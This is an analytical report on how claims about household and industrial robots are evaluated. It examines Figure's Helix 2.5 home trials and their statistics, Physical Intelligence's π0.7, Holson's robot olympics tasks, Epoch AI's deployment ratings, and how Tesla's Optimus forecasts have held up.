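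In the main demonstration, a robot spends four minutes unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes away, reloading the machine and starting it. When its hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure counts 61 separate actions and reports no resets or human intervention. Shorter clips show a robot unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a pill from an organiser, pushing 5 millilitres from a syringe and picking metal parts out of a cluttered box.

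Figure gave no success rates for any of these. A long sequence is hard to complete because the robot has to get every action right. If each of the 61 actions independently succeeded 96% of the time, the robot would finish the whole sequence in only 8% of attempts. The video is therefore good evidence that single actions often work, but not that the robot can be relied on to do the dishes unsupervised.

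Figure had also trained Helix 02 on data from the places where it would work. That limits its commercial value in homes, because each new customer might need more data collection. Figure's *Helix*, from February 2025, had described how laborious that could be, with each new behaviour taking either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations to teach.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure rented the 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and brought in Figure 03 robots to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Adcock (2026) wrote that the robots were working "without any new training". This is accurate if it means no new training for those homes, but Figure had trained the robots elsewhere to do all three chores.

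Figure first pretrained a network on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, to give it broad experience before training it for any particular job. Figure then fine-tuned the network separately for each of three chores, continuing the training on a smaller set of data for that chore. This produced three policies from a common base. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean machine-learning forum, 박 (2026) warns readers not to mistake the shared base for one policy that did everything.

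Figure kept each policy fixed across all 30 homes and did not use the test results to choose which version to run. The robots worked with the sofas, beds and surfaces already in the homes, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that these objects were absent from the data for the three chores. According to 박, they did not check Index, which may well contain similar toys.

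Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors and furniture, dropped the towels without arranging them and messed up the bed. The robot passed only if it finished the whole job. Folding a towel but not putting it in the basket counted as a failure. A trial also ended in failure if a person had to step in for safety. The table combines the scoring rules with the results that 박 copied from Figure's chart.

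| Chore | Required for success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Same network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
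| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The discrepancy makes pretraining look slightly less beneficial than it was.

These rules settle most of the questions that Figure's videos and factory reports had left open, including how many attempts the robots made, what counted as success and what happened when someone intervened. The apple clip that Adcock posted two months later included none of this information. The time limits in the rules are generous, though, since a robot could spend 12 minutes on four towels and still pass. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the task took a little over five minutes. The article also mentions a person handing the robot the basket in the tidying video, which a rule about safety interventions would not cover.

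Figure published about four hours of footage, which lets viewers check how the robots work but is too short for them to recount the results. If a four-towel trial typically takes five minutes, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours.

### How precise is 56%?

Another 420 trials would probably give a slightly different success rate. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.4 percentage points, where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of trials. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from 52% to 61%.

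That interval is too narrow, because trials in the same home resemble each other. A low bed with plenty of space around it is easier to make on every attempt, and a slippery folding surface causes repeated failures in the towel trials. The fourteenth trial in a home therefore adds less information than the first trial in another home.

Statisticians correct for this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if trials in the same home are no more alike than trials in different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. With *m* trials per home, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Figure's test averaged 14 trials per home, so if ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 3.6. The 420 trials would then be equivalent to about 117 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 47% to 65%.

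The value of 0.2 is an assumption. It implies that success rates varied between homes with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which seems plausible for places with different beds and floors. If the company published results for each home, outsiders could measure the value instead of assuming it.

The same formula explains why the number of homes matters so much. With ρ at 0.2, doubling the trials in each home would narrow the margin of error only from 9.0 points to 8.5. Running those extra trials in another 30 homes instead would reduce it to 6.4. Neither would correct for how Figure chose the homes. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园, 2026) says they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. A rented house without its usual occupants may also lack the charging cables and half-finished Lego that would get in a robot's way.

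Adcock and Figure's head of AI, Corey Lynch, emphasised that the robots succeeded at least once in every home, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The overall success rate is much better evidence. With 14 independent trials in each home, a robot that succeeded only a quarter of the time would still have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in all 30 homes.

### Strict scoring and partial credit

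Whole-task scoring can make a robot look less reliable at individual steps than it is. If a robot has an independent 96% chance of putting away each of 14 toys, it puts them all away in 0.96^14, or 56%, of runs. The other 44% count as failures, even though the robot misses fewer than one toy per run on average.

Figure's results imply a rough success rate for each item, if the tidying job counts as 14 toys and the bed as four parts (two pillows and two duvet corners).

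| Chore | Whole job | Implied rate per item | Implied rate per item without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy living room | 40% | 94% | 81% |
| Fold towels | 62% | 89% | 54% |
| Make bed | 67% | 91% | 58% |

Tidying had the lowest score of the three chores but the highest implied success rate per item. Its low score comes largely from the number of toys, so it doesn't show that Helix 2.5 is worse at picking up a toy than at folding a towel. The rates are approximate, and if failures cluster, so that a bad run leaves several toys on the floor, the true rates per item would be lower.

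Partial credit has the opposite fault. If each toy were scored separately, the robot with 96% reliability would get 96%, and a reader might not realise that it left the job unfinished in nearly half of its runs. A parent may not mind picking up the last toy, but someone who wants to come home to a tidy room needs to know how often the robot finishes the job. A company can publish both figures, which would also show outsiders whether a robot usually fails by a little or a lot.

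Because errors compound over a run, Helix 2.5 would have to raise its success rate per toy from about 94% to 99.25% to clear 14 toys in 90% of runs. That means making about one-eighth as many mistakes.

Tony Zhao, chief executive of the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, responded to the release by arguing that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. His company had reported that its ACT-2 model folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 autonomous attempts, or 99.1%. 极客公园 notes that the results are not directly comparable because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. But the number of items explains only part of the gap. At 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold four in a row 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. The rest could come from differences in the policies, the robots, the fabrics or how familiar the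 test sites were, and the two totals are not enough to tell which.

Zhao's point about reliability in the home is better supported. A household that gave Helix 2.5 three such chores a day would see more than one failure a day on average. The 183 failures include both forgotten toys and cases where someone had to stop the robot for safety, and the totals don't show how many there were of each. Readiness for homes depends on that split at least as much as on the 56% success rate. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure stressed the result does not mean it has solved general-purpose humanoids.

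### What pretraining contributed

The best part of the release is a controlled comparison. Figure trained two sets of policies with the same network design, settings and data for each chore, and tested both under the same conditions. The policies that started with weights from pretraining on Index succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 8% for those that started with random weights.

The 48-point difference is far too large to be chance, since its margin of error is only about ten points even with a correlation of 0.2 within homes. The benefit also appeared in all three chores. Pretraining was the only thing Figure changed, so the comparison shows that pretraining on Index greatly improved the robots' performance in these homes.

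Figure ran the comparison blind, presumably by not telling testers which policy they were watching. This makes it harder for testers to favour one policy, for instance by waiting longer to step in when it gets into trouble. With a gap this wide, testers could probably often guess which policy was running, but lenient scoring could hardly have produced the gap, because a toy is either in the basket or on the floor.

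The comparison is weaker evidence that Index is better than other ways of pretraining. *π0.7*, a paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues, notes that developers of general-purpose policies more commonly start from a network already trained on images and text. Figure's comparison policy learned only from the data for its chore, so the result shows that Index is much better than no pretraining. To show that Index is also better than the usual kind, Figure would need to test a third set of policies that started from a model trained on images and text.

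It is also unclear how much direct practice the network got from Index. Figure reports that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, which suggests that the robots drew on broader experience. But a small share of a huge dataset can still contain a lot of practice. Contributors around the world upload about 35 minutes of video per second, according to 爱范儿, or about 50,000 hours a day. Before filtering, 1.90% of one day's uploads would be more than 900 hours. Using such data is legitimate, but the network may have been trained on a lot of video of people folding towels.

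Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's performance. It pretrained four networks of the same size on increasing amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the networks' errors in predicting the next movement in recordings that Figure had held back from training. Figure used the results from the three networks trained on less data to predict the error of the fourth, and missed by 0.54% of the total change in error across the range.

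If this pattern continues, it would weaken Levine's view that developers cannot yet count on predictable improvement in robotics. But Figure measured prediction error, which can fall without the robot finishing more chores. A policy can predict thousands of easy arm movements more accurately and still close its fingers too early on a towel. Testing all four networks in homes would have shown whether success rises as smoothly as prediction error falls. Figure has good reason to hope it does, because it has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing power.

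### Matching Helix 02 with half the data

Figure also claims that Helix 2.5 achieved a success rate comparable to Helix 02's with half as much task data. The Helix 02 policy had training data from the place where Figure tested it, while Helix 2.5 had to work in 30 unfamiliar homes. According to 腾讯科技, Figure summarises this as halving the cost of specifying a behaviour while expanding its deployment range 30-fold.

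This claim is much weaker than the one about pretraining. Press accounts of the comparison give neither Helix 02's success rate nor the number of trials behind it. If Figure had run 20 trials and Helix 02 had succeeded in 56% of them, its true rate could be from about 34% to 78%, even before accounting for all the trials coming from one place. With so few trials, two models described as "comparable" could differ substantially.

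Several things also changed between the two models. For example, Helix 02 started from a model trained on images and text, whereas Helix 2.5 was trained only on Index before fine-tuning. Unlike in the controlled comparison, readers therefore can't attribute the result to a single change.

"Half the data" refers only to the examples collected for each chore. It excludes Index, which had received more than 16 million videos and for which Figure had paid contributors $15 million, according to 爱范儿. A company can spread that cost over many chores and robots, so the saving may be real for the hundredth chore even if the first three cost far more. The factor of 30 is the number of homes Figure rented, so renting 60 would have given the same policies a range "60 times" greater.

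Even if the numbers held up, the comparison would matter for assessing a harsher criticism from Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon. Ensslen praised Figure for publishing its success rate but argued that the rate proves that learning by imitation does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time.

That definition combines generalization with reliability. To measure generalization alone, Figure would have to run the Helix 2.5 policies in rooms where the company had collected training data and compare the result with the 56%. The claim about Helix 02 is a hint that robots may perform almost as well in a new home, but it compares different models.

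### Physical Intelligence's π0.7

Figure presents Helix 2.5 as the first demonstration on this scale of a humanoid using its whole body in unfamiliar homes. Developers of other kinds of robots had been working on unfamiliar homes for longer. Physical Intelligence used cleaning a new home as the motivating example for π0.5 in April 2025 and published the π0.7 paper a year later.

The paper discloses a lot about the model. The model has about 5 billion parameters, of which 4 billion come from a model that Google had already trained on images and text, and 860 million belong to a smaller network that produces the movements. The training data include demonstrations by people controlling robots, videos of people doing tasks, material from the web, and recordings of earlier policies running autonomously, including their failures.

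A policy that imitates failed attempts as well as successful ones will also imitate the mistakes, so Ai and colleagues label the recordings. The labels include how long the attempt took, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment. The network learns what good and bad attempts look like, and when it runs on a robot, the operators can ask for a fast attempt of the highest quality.

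The model can also receive a picture of its next goal. An instruction to open the fridge door doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so a separate image generator draws how the scene should look a few moments later. The model then tries to make the scene match the picture.

According to the paper, π0.7 can make espresso, fold laundry and peel vegetables without extra training for each task. It also transferred T-shirt folding to a robot that had never trained on laundry, and matched expert human operators controlling that robot. The operators were attempting the task for the first time, so they might outperform the policy with practice.

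In another test, the model loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coached it through each step. The researchers could then use the coaching to train a higher-level policy to give the instructions. Only in this second stage would the system choose the steps without a person. The same distinction applied to the company's espresso run.

π0.7 and Helix 2.5 therefore generalize in different directions. Figure kept the robot and the chores fixed and changed the homes and objects. Physical Intelligence also changed the robot, and asked for new combinations of skills. Its model didn't need separate fine-tuning for each chore, whereas Figure's did. On the other hand, the robots in the paper work with arms and grippers, and did not face the problem of walking around a bed and keeping their balance while pulling a duvet. A higher success rate for either model would not show that it was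 better, because the companies used different robots, tasks and scoring rules.

### Later releases

*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) still described Helix 2.5 as Figure's latest system in October, and no Helix 3 has appeared in the news since. Google DeepMind has moved faster, releasing Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the model as controlling a robot "from feet to fingertips". *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one model could control an entire humanoid, but that its dexterity still lagged.

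Google DeepMind followed with its next version on 10 November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model and lists dexterity, reliability and safety among the improvements. Sharing a version number with Figure's model is no evidence that the two are equally capable. Ranking them would require testing both on the same chores in the same homes, with the same scoring rules and preferably on the same robot.

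Figure can measure its own progress more easily now that it has a written protocol and a baseline of 56%. It could test its next model on the same three chores, under the same rules, in 30 homes that neither model has trained in. It should also test Helix 2.5 in those homes, because they might be easier than the first set.

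## Outside challenges and reviews: the Humanoid Olympic Games and Epoch AI's task ratings

Figure chose the chores, the homes and the scoring rules for its test of Helix 2.5. Outsiders can make some of those choices instead, without running a robot. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of tasks for companies to attempt. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI judged what companies had already published against a common scale. In both cases, most of the evidence still came from the companies.

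### Holson's fifteen tasks

The World Humanoid Robot Games had disappointed Holson, who thought people mainly wanted robots to do their chores. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), he set 15 everyday tasks, grouped into five events with a bronze, silver and gold task each, and filmed himself doing the tasks in a robot costume.

Holson picked tasks that he expected policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations to fail. The operators can't feel how hard the robot is pushing, and they can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He also guessed from videos that robots were precise only to within one to three centimetres. Folding a towel is possible despite these limits, but he thought turning a key or peeling an orange would require new techniques.

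An entry had to be a continuous video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. He accepted robots on wheels, so entrants didn't need to be humanoids. If entrants were honest, these rules prevented cuts, sped-up playback and hidden operators, but a company could still film as many takes as it liked.

The table shows who had completed each task by the time Holson set a second round.

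| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
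| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 challenges. The company's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), counts ten. The eleventh is probably peeling an orange, which its robot did with a metal tool, against the rules. The result with the key is also open to dispute, because Holson wanted someone to drop a keyring into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence had the robot pick the key up from a table.

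### Nine hours of data and a 52% success rate

Physical Intelligence published its results in December 2025, about three months after the challenge. It started from a model based on π0.6, which it had already trained on many kinds of robot work, and fine-tuned it on new demonstrations of each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of demonstrations, and turning the sock inside out took about eight.

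The robots were not humanoids. They had simple pincer grippers and stood in a fixed position for some tasks. The result shows how much a policy can do with basic hardware. It is indirect evidence about humanoids, whose makers could train similar policies but would also have to keep the robot balanced.

The company also fine-tuned a standard model that had been pretrained on images and text but not on robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the model based on π0.6. This suggests that pretraining on physical activity can work much better than pretraining on images and text alone, which Figure's test of Helix 2.5 did not settle. Physical Intelligence's data came largely from robots, though, while Figure's came largely from videos of people.

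On average, the policies completed a task in 52% of attempts. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts must have averaged about 42% progress. Physical Intelligence acknowledged that the policies were often inconsistent and that it had not done everything it could to make them reliable. It did not give the number of attempts.

The challenge awarded medals for a single good take, and a robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of producing one within five attempts. If Holson had allowed only one attempt at each task, the company could have expected about five medals from its ten tasks. A list of medals also omits companies that tried a task, failed and sent no video.

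Holson's challenge is still better evidence than a video of a task the company chose. Physical Intelligence could not pick only tasks that suited its robot, and the two golds it failed to win showed that its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided. The short time between the challenge and the results also shows that the company could teach its robots a new, fairly difficult task with about a working day's worth of recordings.

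### Where the forecast went wrong

Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to do some bronze tasks in the first month or two, silver and gold tasks over the next six months, and the hardest in 12 to 18 months. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the post that opened the second round, he estimates that the results came about 15 months early.

The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* includes a passage, evidently by Holson, admitting that he was wrong to think spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and turning a sock inside out needed a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras and pincers. Holson now thinks that a camera on the wrist lets a robot judge force by sight. When the robot presses a knife into bread, for example, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening.

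Holson underestimated what better training could achieve with existing hardware, but he was right that some tasks would need better hands. He had predicted that hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away, partly because a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit in a sleeve would be hard to build. Physical Intelligence gave the same reason for not attempting the task.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He changed his estimate because he had not expected even a demonstration of useful household work so soon. But he also warns of "a long road" from a laboratory video to a product. Waymo's self-driving cars were on roads in 2009, and he could not buy a ride until 2024. He says Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He estimates that each step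 towards generalization takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months.

The progress made by December 2025 would have surprised a sceptic who had dismissed robot videos that September. However, the medals did not prove that the robots' skills were reliable, since they failed nearly half the time even on tasks they had specifically trained for.

### The second round

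The new list also has 15 tasks. They include catching a thrown egg, turning to page 67 of a paperback, putting a cover on a duvet, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Several require fast movement, unlike any of the tasks on the first list.

Holson tightened the scoring for cleaning tasks after commenters complained that robots waved a sponge around without cleaning much. A robot must now wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. He also dropped the requirement that videos play at normal speed, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to obey it. Videos still can't have cuts, but viewers may again have to work out how fast the robot was moving.

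One silver task is to drive a nail flush into wood with an ordinary hammer. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids struggled to hammer nails at the August 2026 games in Beijing. Making a bed is a bronze task, but Figure's bed-making with Helix 2.5 would not automatically qualify, because Holson also requires a top sheet, a bottom sheet and decorative pillows.

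### Epoch AI's five categories

A medal shows that a robot did something once. In Epoch AI's review, *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) tried to establish how close robots were to doing tasks as regular work. They defined 14 tasks, collected the public evidence on each, and interviewed roboticists. They considered how reliable, fast and expensive the best robots were and whether those robots could handle new places and objects, then put each task into one of five categories.

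| Category | What robots have shown | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
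| Pilot deployment | Real work within a limited area or role | Moving a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value that meets safety and quality standards | Picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |

The ratings cover robots of any shape, so a high rating may reflect only the performance of non-humanoid robots. Of the 11 industrial and household tasks, only picking and placing varied items is in either deployment category. That rating is based on Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a machine for unloading boxes. Rivière and Denain conclude that the humanoid form is rarely the best for industrial work.

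Epoch AI also assessed the video of a robot using a key, which had helped Physical Intelligence win a gold medal. The robot was about five times slower than a person, and there was no evidence that it could open other locks. It turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggested that it had been trained on those locks. Based on this video and other companies' demonstrations, Epoch AI rated inserting small objects as having "significant limits in lab". The rating is compatible with the medal, because Holson asked whether a robot could use a key, while Epoch AI asked whether robots could insert keys and other small objects they had not trained on.

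### How package sorting got its rating

Epoch AI defined package sorting as handling cartons, padded envelopes and plastic bags on a conveyor well enough to replace a worker at that position. The main evidence was Figure's uncut one-hour video from June 2025, which showed a robot turning packages to expose their barcodes and flattening plastic ones so a scanner could read them. The robot sometimes struggled but recovered.

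Rivière and Denain put reliability at over 95%, slightly more than Figure's detailed results support. Figure's percentages also covered only barcode placement, which is one part of the job.

The review also estimated that the robot was roughly four times slower than an average worker. Figure's robots took a little over four seconds per package, so the estimate implies that an average worker handles about one package a second. The intern in Figure's 2026 contest averaged 2.79 seconds per package, which would make the 2025 robot only about 1.5 times slower. The intern may not be typical, but the review's estimate looks too pessimistic.

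The reviewers rated the task "validated in lab" because they thought the robot was reliable enough to try in a real workplace but knew of no workplace that had tried it, which kept the task out of the next category. They did not base the rating on either number. Nearly all their evidence of the robot's skill came from one company's video.

### How laundry folding got its rating

For laundry, the reviewers could draw on evidence from several companies. The task was to fold ordinary clothes and linen well enough to satisfy an average person, and the robot was allowed up to ten times as long as a human.

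Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its π0.6 model had also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Figure's humanoid had folded towels. Dyna Robotics had the best evidence of sustained work. Besides its 24-hour napkin run, its robot had folded more than 200,000 towels in three months at a commercial laundry, or about 2,200 a day. At the reported acceptance rate of 99%, about 2,000 of those towels would have been rejected.

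Rivière and Denain kept laundry at "validated in lab" because no company had commercially deployed a robot for the full range of clothes. Dyna's work would have justified at least a pilot rating if the task had been folding towels.

The evidence of endurance came from Dyna, though, and most of the evidence of variety came from Physical Intelligence. No single robot had shown both. The reviewers applied different standards to this kind of gap. They marked kitchen cleaning down partly because no one robot had combined loading the dishwasher, putting things away and wiping surfaces. But they rated moving a person through a building as a pilot deployment, although no single system had done that whole task either. Requiring one robot to do the whole task is the more useful standard, because a buyer gets one robot.

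### New places and slow robots

The review's main finding is that companies rarely show transfer, meaning success with new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations use a robot that engineers have fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a company explicitly shows it. Transfer matters less in a warehouse, which the owner can arrange around the robot, than in a home, where people buy new pans or move the furniture.

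Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it performed nearly as well as a comparison model that had trained in those test homes, though it often failed on the first try. Figure's account of Helix 2.5 doesn't include this kind of comparison.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. The reviewers don't regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while its owner is out. This argument is sound for homes but weaker for workplaces. A robot working 20 hours a day can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. A robot ten times slower would do only a quarter of a person's daily work, so it would have to be very cheap.

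### Ratings that later results would change

Package sorting has the strongest case for a higher rating. Figure's 200-hour run would not be enough, because it took place at the company's headquarters, but several Chinese logistics centres have since put robots to work:

- In August 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) reported a deployment at China Post's centre in Guangzhou. China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026) identifies robots on the city's sorting lines as humanoids.
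- In November, two humanoids began a trial at a centre in Chengdu run by the delivery company SF Express, where they place parcels on a conveyor with the label facing up, according to Radio China International's *Roboter-Power für den „Double 11“-Ansturm in Chengdu* (2026).
- China Post also has 45 humanoids from the company Robotera at its centre in Hangzhou, as Łysoń (2026), in *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie*, reports.

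These deployments would move package sorting to "pilot deployment". China Post itself has confirmed the deployment described in *ChinaPost confirms longest running, large-scale humanoid robot deployment* (Henry-Fellows, 2026), so the evidence no longer comes only from robot makers. Production deployment would require proven economic value, but Łysoń presents China Post as still trying to find out why a sorting centre should use humanoids at all.

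Xinhua reports a maximum sorting speed of 1,200 parcels an hour but no error rate. Radio China International gives the same number for Chengdu without specifying whether it applies to each robot or to the pair. At 1,200 an hour around the clock, a robot would sort 28,800 parcels a day, less than half a percent of the about 6.5 million mail items the Guangzhou centre processes daily.

Later results probably wouldn't raise the household ratings. Helix 2.5 strengthened the evidence that humanoids can tidy and fold in unfamiliar homes, but its 56% success rate is a reason to keep those tasks out of the deployment categories. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced two releases relevant to lower-rated tasks. One gives its models a memory for jobs longer than ten minutes, which could help a robot clean a whole kitchen, and the other speeds up training for precise work such as inserting small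 objects. To change the ratings, the company would still have to show a robot cleaning a whole kitchen, or inserting keys and other objects it had not trained on.

### What a review can't recover

Rivière and Denain often discounted weak evidence. They judged that 1X's NEO did not appear to be autonomous when it watered plants. They also found it hard to tell how fast a robot put earphones into their case in a video from the robotics company SkildAI, because the playback speed changed.

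Where companies published no success rate, the reviewers sometimes inferred one from continued use. For example, they reasoned that underwater robots must be well over 99% reliable because several organisations had used them commercially for years. The inference is reasonable because customers tend to abandon machines that keep failing, but a less reliable robot can also stay in use if it has enough support. According to the review, Loki Robotics reported running its cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but also noted that many unusual situations had required teleoperation.

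Missing evidence can also make a rating too low. A company may keep a successful deployment private at a customer's request, or describe it only in a language the reviewers don't read. For package sorting, the reviewers allowed for this by writing that "to our knowledge" no one had deployed such a robot.

The ratings also can't yet show how fast robots are improving, because they describe a single date. Even a second round would miss a lot of progress, since a robot could double its speed or halve its errors without changing category. Rivière and Denain have since turned to robot production, and Epoch AI's author page *Jean-Stanislas Denain* lists their April 2026 report on how quickly it could grow.

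## Promised dates and production counts: Tesla, Figure, UBTech and Unitree

Humanoid companies also announce what their robots will do later and how many they will build. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index notes that most company milestones are framed in the future tense. If such a milestone comes with a date, readers can check it once that date passes, and a company that makes enough dated forecasts gives them a basis for judging its next one.

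Musk has forecast dates for Tesla's Optimus since 2021, often on calls with investors, and transcripts preserve his wording.

### Five years of Optimus forecasts

The table below covers dated forecasts about prototypes, production, useful work and sales to outsiders. It leaves out forecasts without a deadline because they can't be scored. In January 2025, for example, Musk predicted that Optimus could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue (Fortune, 2025). At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he suggested that it might one day provide about 80% of Tesla's revenue. Tesla reports no Optimus revenue today (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

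Longport reports the October 2025 forecast, and *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the April 2026 call. The date for outside deliveries in the last row comes from *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (每经网, 2026).

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | End of 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production of a first version, "hopefully" | End of 2023 | Missed by about 32 months |
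| April 2024 | Useful tasks in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed by at least 13 months |
| April 2024 | Possible sales outside Tesla | End of 2025 | Missed by 11 months so far |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025 | End of 2025 | Almost certainly missed, by about 10 months |
| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies | End of 2026 | Open, but Musk has since given a later date |
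| October 2025 | Start of the production line | End of 2026 | Met by October 2026 |
| April 2026 | Start of production | August 2026 | Probably met |
| April 2026 | Useful work outside Tesla | End of 2027 | Open |
| April 2026 | Start of production at a second factory | Summer 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | A very useful robot, made at scale | End of 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | Deliveries to outside customers | About the end of 2027 | Open |

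Tesla confirmed in a written update on 21 October 2026 that Optimus production had begun at its plant in Fremont, California, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites figures from the news site The Information, according to which Tesla built a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August.

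Those figures also make it very unlikely that Tesla built several thousand robots in 2025. Tesla was still building a few dozen a week the following spring, so its production rate would have had to be much higher in 2025 and then collapse. If the August rate continued, Tesla's total probably reached several thousand in the autumn of 2026. The ten-month delay in the table is based on that estimate.

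### Scoring the record

Seven of the twelve forecasts can be scored so far, one of them because Tesla met it early. The other five are still open. Tesla met three of the seven, or 43%. If those three count as zero delay, the median delay across the seven is about ten months. Across the four that Tesla missed, the median is at least a year, and it will keep growing until Tesla sells a robot to someone else.

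These measures depend heavily on a few judgements. Tesla said in June 2024 that two Optimus robots were doing tasks in one of its factories, so a lenient scorer could count the forecast of useful factory work as met. That would raise the share to four of seven and cut the median delay to zero. The table lists the forecast as missed because Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla was not using it in its factories in a material way. A strict scorer might not accept the August production figures as proof that the new line had started, which would lower the share to two of seven.

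The sample is also very small. If the seven forecasts were independent, three successes would give a 95% interval of about 10% to 82% for Tesla's underlying hit rate. They aren't independent, because two of the three successes refer to the same start of production. Adding more of Musk's forecasts could change the percentage again.

The kinds of forecast that Tesla met are more informative. It met its deadlines for showing a prototype and starting a production line, which are largely under a company's control. It missed its deadlines for having robots do useful work, making thousands of them and selling them to outside customers. Those goals depend on robots that work well, suppliers that deliver good parts in volume, and customers who want the product.

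Musk's latest forecast, a very useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, is the same kind of forecast as the three that missed. The rule of succession is one simple way to turn such a record into a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results, so no successes in three attempts becomes one in five, or a 20% chance that the next forecast will come true. The rule assumes that, before seeing any results, a reader considers every hit rate equally likely.

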